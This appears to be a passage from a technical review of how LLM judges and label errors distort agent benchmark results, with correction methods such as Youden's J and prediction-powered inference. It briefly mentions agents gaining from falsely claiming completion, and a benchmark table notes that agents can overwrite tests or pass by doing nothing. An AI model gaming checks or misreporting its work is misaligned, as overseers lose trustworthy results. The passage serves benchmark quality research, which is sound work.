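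iPrefBench leaves less to the judge's discretion than iOSWorld does. The judge's prompt includes the details the user had in mind and an instruction to follow the literal wording of each criterion. An attempt succeeds only if it meets all of the roughly five criteria for its task. In iOSWorld, the judge evaluates an average of 8.4 criteria but also gives a separate overall verdict, so it has to decide whether a small omission matters.

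This difference may explain the result, but Ning and colleagues tried only one replacement judge. In iOSWorld, most pairs of judges agreed well, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.90, and only GPT-5.4 agreed less with the others. A third judge might also have differed from the others in iPrefBench. The 96.4% agreement also covers all seven agents together. The two judges disagreed on about 33 verdicts, which would have little effect on the ranking if spread evenly across agents but could change it if most concerned one or two.

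### Why a panel keeps a shared bias

Asking several models and taking a vote reduces the errors that each makes independently. It does not remove an error they have in common. Suppose judge i gives a trajectory the score

y_i = t + b + e_i

where t is the correct score, b is a bias that all the judges share and e_i is the judge's own error. The average score from n judges is t + b + (Σ e_i)/n. The last term shrinks as n grows, but b stays the same.

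Voting can make a bias worse. Andrade and colleagues sampled repeated verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were right 48% of the time on failures and 91% of the time on successes. If nine such verdicts were independent, their majority would be right on about 45% of failures and nearly all successes. In an actual test, a majority of eight verdicts recognised 48% of failures, compared with 47% for a single verdict.

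Combining models from different families helps if their biases differ, as GPT-5-mini's and Qwen2.5-VL's did on phone tasks. But all 14 judges that Andrade and colleagues compared, built on models from four companies, overestimated the agents' success rates, so a panel of those judges would have overestimated them too.

Judges' individual errors also overlap. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of n judges provides about as much information as

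n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. With that correlation, no panel could exceed 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8 votes, however many judges it had. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. The panel did outperform every individual judge.

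Two studies of other text labels found similar overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges of chat answers were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models classified 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of the models' shared errors came from choosing "contradiction" too often, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of items.

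None of these three studies covers agent tasks, but a panel would probably have had the same weakness in iOSWorld. The other five judges would have outvoted GPT-5.4 and removed the most extreme verdicts. But each of those five also passed fewer attempts than people did, so their majority would probably still have been too strict. The five agree closely with one another, so their strictness is visible only when their verdicts are compared with the human labels.

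## How do label errors change benchmark results, and can they be corrected?

Label errors usually make the differences between agents, or between categories of task, look smaller than they are. They can also reverse a ranking if a judge is more lenient with one agent than with another. Benchmark builders can use a random sample of human labels to correct overall figures such as success rates, but this doesn't identify which individual labels are wrong.

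### How a judge's errors affect a ranking

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones. One agent succeeds on 40% of tasks and another on 50%. The judge passes 0.9 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 48% of the first agent's attempts and 0.9 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 55% of the second's. Both scores are too high, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7.

If R is the share of successes that the judge accepts and F the share of failures, an agent with a true success rate of θ gets the score

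p = F + (R − F)θ

The measured gap between two agents is therefore the true gap multiplied by R − F, which is 0.7 here. This factor is much smaller for some judges. In Andrade and colleagues' test on VisualWebArena, GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 94% of successes and 69% of failures, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 2.5 points. With GPT-5 as the judge, it would appear as 5.4 points. Smaller gaps are also harder to distinguish from chance, so detecting one takes roughly 1/(R − F)² times as many tasks, which is twice as many at 0.7 and 16 times as many at 0.25.

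The judge still ranks the agents correctly in these cases because it makes errors at the same rates for both. But suppose it accepts only 5% of the second agent's failures. That agent then scores 0.9 × 50% + 0.05 × 50% = 47.5%, below the first agent's 48%, although its true success rate is 10 points higher. This could easily happen in practice, because Advani found that judges can be more lenient when an agent claims to have finished. An agent that reports its failures honestly could therefore lose to a weaker one that doesn't.

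### How misplaced tasks blur categories

Suppose a dataset contains 900 file-management tasks, of which an agent completes 80%, and 100 image-editing tasks, of which it completes 40%. A labeller puts one in ten tasks from each category in the other category, for example by labelling the photo-renaming task as image editing. The image-editing group then contains 90 image tasks and 90 file tasks, and the agent's measured success rate on it is 60%. The rate for the file-management group barely changes, at 79.5%. The measured gap is 19.5 points instead of 40, and nearly all of the distortion is in the smaller category.

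For two categories A and B, the relationship is

measured gap = true gap × (P_A + P_B − 1)

where P_A and P_B are the precision of each label. Gemini's "Domain Context" label, which Khelifi and colleagues tested, had a precision of 52%, and 94% of the files without the label were correctly left out. Any difference between the two groups of files would therefore appear at less than half its true size. The formula holds if the misplaced tasks are typical of their true category. If a labeller mostly misplaced the hardest file-management tasks, the measured gap could be larger than the formula predicts.

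### The standard correction

A builder who knows a labeller's error rates can work backwards from the observed share to the true one. The formula comes from medical statistics, where the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are ill. Recall is called sensitivity there, and specificity is the share of true negatives that the test gets right. The observed share p consists of true positives and false ones:

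p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge in the first example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, so an observed 48% is corrected to (0.48 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 40%, the true rate.

The same formula applies to category labels, such as the 207 of 1,000 tasks (20.7%) labelled as similar to OSWorld's in Computer Agent Arena. Wang and colleagues published no error rates for these labels, so any correction has to use assumed ones. With an assumed sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90, the true share would be (0.207 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 15.3%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

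| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 15.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 20.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.0% |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 32.2% |

The claim that most user tasks differ from OSWorld's holds in every row. It would be false only if the model had missed nearly 60% of the similar tasks. The comparison of agents between the two groups is less reliable. Under the assumptions in the first row, only about 122 of the 207 tasks labelled similar belong in that group, and the measured difference in an agent's success rate between the groups would be about 55% of the true difference.

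The formula also corrects only the total and doesn't identify the 85 or so tasks that don't belong, so it doesn't help someone who wants to train an agent on the similar tasks.

### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J, a standard measure of test quality. A judge that guesses has a J of 0, so the formula has no solution. When J is small, the formula magnifies every error in the estimated rates by 1/J.

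The correction also fails if a builder uses one set of error rates for agents that the judge treats differently. In the earlier example, the second agent scored 47.5% because the judge accepted only 5% of its failures. With the first agent's error rates, its corrected score is (0.475 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 39.3%, still below the first agent's 40%. With the second agent's own specificity of 0.95, the corrected score is 0.425 / 0.85 = 50%, its true score.

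*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions, and Mistral Large judged the answers. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
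| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The uncorrected verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. In mathematics, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced false confidence in a wrong answer. Fiedler therefore recommends checking J for each model, but cautions that a good result is no guarantee.

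The problem may be milder for some agent benchmarks than for these exam answers. Andrade and colleagues' judge recognised the same share of failures for agents built on two model families. But builders can only find out whether this is true of their benchmark by having people label attempts from each agent, which removes much of the saving from using the same error rates for every agent.

### Intervals for judge-based scores

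The estimated error rates are themselves uncertain, and the interval around a corrected score should reflect that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of attempts judged, s₁ and s₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled successes and failures used to estimate them. Judging more attempts shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on the number of human-labelled attempts.

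Lee and colleagues tested the method on human votes between chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The method reduced the bias for all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they could distinguish only chatbots with very different win rates.

They also give an example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, for which about 200 human labels bring the interval below 10 points. The observed pass rate in that example is 30%, the rate this judge would report for an agent that never succeeds. At an observed rate of 50%, their formula requires nearly 900 labels, divided equally between successes and failures.

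A builder with that many human labels could skip the judge and report the success rate in the human sample. Lee and colleagues compare that rate with the corrected score from a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. Even if the judge grades unlimited attempts, the corrected score is more precise only if sensitivity and specificity exceed about 85%. At 90%, it is more precise for agents that succeed on roughly 17% to 83% of tasks. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

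### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses human labels only to estimate error rates and ignores what they show directly about the agent. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use both. Their method takes the average of many model labels, then subtracts the model's average error on a small human-labelled sample:

estimate = average model label − average of (model label − human label)

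Suppose a judge passes 48% of 2,000 attempts by an agent. People label another 200 random attempts by the same agent, and the judge labels those as well:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked success | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| People marked failure | 22 | 94 | 116 |
| Total | 98 | 102 | 200 |

On this sample, the judge passed 49% and people passed 42%, so the judge is 7 points too generous. The estimate is 48% − 7% = 41%. The margin of error is

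1.96 × √(σ²_error/n + σ²_model/N)

where σ²_error is the variance of the difference between model and human labels, σ²_model is the variance of the model's labels, and n and N are the sizes of the small and large samples. If the model is accurate, the differences are mostly zero and the first term is small.

The original method can do worse than human labels alone if the model is poor. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's labels a weight λ:

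estimate = human average + λ × (model average on the large sample − model average on the small one)

With λ = 1, this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model. The procedure chooses the weight that gives the narrowest interval, which is about 0.63 in this example. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 2,000 verdicts, uncorrected | 48.0% | ±2.2 points |
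| 200 human labels alone | 42.0% | ±6.8 |
| Correction formula | 40.6% | ±7.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 41.0% | ±5.7 |
| PPI++ | 41.4% | ±5.1 |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest margin of error but is the least trustworthy, because that margin accounts for chance and not for the judge's bias. PPI++ uses 200 human labels to reach the precision of about 365. If ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones, n human labels can give at most the precision of n/(1 − ρ²), however many model labels are added. Here ρ is about 0.71, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. A judge that was right on 91% of both successes and failures, close to the best result on phone tasks, could triple it.

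In Fiedler's biology comparison, the judge was so poor that no method was fully reliable. Only PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the human-labelled sample to come from the same population as the rest of the attempts. Suppose a builder reuses human labels from an old agent that succeeded on 20% of tasks. The judge from the first example would have passed 34% of that agent's attempts, an overestimate of 14 points. If a new agent succeeds on 50% of tasks, the judge passes 55%, and subtracting 14 points gives 41%. The correction formula gives the correct 50%, because it only requires the judge's error rates to stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. Fiedler's results suggest that the error rates may change too, so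 labelling a new sample for each agent is safer when the budget allows.

The model's labels must also be independent of the human sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train the model and to correct its labels makes the errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. Tuning a judge's prompt on the 200 human-labelled attempts would cause the same problem. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs. Researchers who assume every model label is correct when planning a study will collect too few human labels.

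### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how label errors affect research findings. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 social-science tasks, such as classifying the ideology of party manifestos. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each model's. They use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions that arise from the choice of model or prompt, whether or not the researcher intended them.

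| Labels from | False differences found | True differences missed | Differences reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true difference, so a researcher who tested mostly one kind would face a somewhat different risk.

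Label errors that are equally common in both groups can shrink a true difference until a study misses it. Errors that are more common in one group can create a difference that doesn't exist. Random labels rarely produce a false difference, because their errors are equally common in both groups. GPT-4o's labels produced one in about a quarter of the cases where human labels showed no difference, five times the 5% that the significance test is supposed to allow.

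High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with a weighted F1 of 93% still carried a 50% risk. Tasks on which people agreed closely were no safer than others, and passing the Alternative Annotator Test, described earlier, did not guarantee sound conclusions. The risk was highest for results near the significance threshold. Some of those reversals would probably also occur with a second set of human labels, since small differences in the data can change a borderline result.

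Baumann and colleagues found it easy to manipulate results deliberately. By choosing among the models and a few prompt wordings, they could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no true difference existed, and reverse 68% of the true differences. A benchmark builder who tried several judges and kept the one that gave the most attractive ranking would have similar freedom to manipulate the results.

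With 100 human labels alone, the rate of false differences was about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. Corrections related to prediction-powered inference lowered the rate to about the intended 5%, but raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels.

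The study's best model, GPT-4o, is well behind those of late 2026, which probably make fewer errors. But among Llama models, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the risk by only 5 points. The study also covers short texts such as tweets, and agent trajectories are longer and harder to judge.

### Distortions in published agent benchmarks

Faults in scripts and tasks can distort scores as much as a poor judge. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers outcome validity (a positive grade shows that the agent did the task), task validity (an agent can do the task only if it has the ability being tested) and reporting. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with outcome validity, seven with task validity and all ten with reporting.

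| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the tasks that are meant to be impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% is possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests omit some input shapes and memory layouts | Correctness is about 31 points too high |
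| WebArena | Text matching and a model judge accept some wrong answers | Scores are 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

The do-nothing agent beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the airline tasks. In WebArena, the judge marked a travel time of 53 minutes as correct when the right answer was 63. The 28% figure for OSWorld may be an upper limit. Thirteen of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%) were broken, so the agent would lose that much only if it could have solved all 13.

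Zhu and colleagues also show how a benchmark could report its own label errors, using BIRD, which tests models on turning questions into database queries. An earlier check of 500 reference queries found 11.65% of them wrong. Allowing for these errors, they estimate that the leading entry scores between 66.8% and 71.4%, compared with a published 74.9%, and ranks anywhere from first to thirteenth. Part of that range of ranks comes from ordinary sampling error, since under the same rule the leader could rank anywhere from first to about seventh even with perfect labels.

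Their adjustment may move scores in the wrong direction. They assume that 11.65% of recorded passes and 11.65% of recorded failures are wrong, which lowers a score of 74.9% to 69.1%. The standard correction assumes instead that the grader misgrades 11.65% of correct queries and 11.65% of incorrect ones, which raises the score to 82.5%. The share of faulty reference queries supports neither assumption, because a faulty reference can reject a correct query but accepts an incorrect one only if both contain the same mistake. To find out which way the score should move, someone has to regrade a sample of the recorded passes and failures.

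### What a dataset paper should publish about its labels

Many papers publish too little information to apply any of these corrections. Baumann and colleagues found that 48 of 85 papers recommending language models for labelling ignored validation. Rystrøm and colleagues cite earlier work that found fewer than 20% of studies tested whether their reported differences were statistically significant.

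The recommendations of Fiedler, Zhu and colleagues, and Baumann and colleagues overlap considerably. Combined with the problems described in earlier sections, they suggest that a dataset paper should publish:

1. The exact model version, prompt, settings and codebook, and what the labeller saw, such as the last screenshot or the reference solution.
2. Every model and prompt the builders tried, how they chose among them, and whether they used separate human labels for the choice and for the final score.
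3. How they drew the human sample, how many items it contains, who labelled it, whether those people saw the model's labels first, and how often they agreed before any discussion.
4. The full table of human labels against model labels, as counts. For a judge, this means four numbers for each agent, like those in the example of 200 attempts. For categories, it means a row and a column for every category.
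5. Results before and after correction, with the name of the method and intervals that include the uncertainty in the human sample.
6. Results under a second judge, and the score of an agent that does nothing.
7. The human and model labels themselves, with the trajectories where privacy allows.

The fourth item is the shortest and probably the most useful. Readers can use its counts to calculate precision, recall, kappa and J, check whether the judge treats agents differently, and correct the published scores. If Computer Agent Arena's builders had published four such counts for their 1,000 sorted tasks, the 20.7% could have been corrected without assuming error rates.
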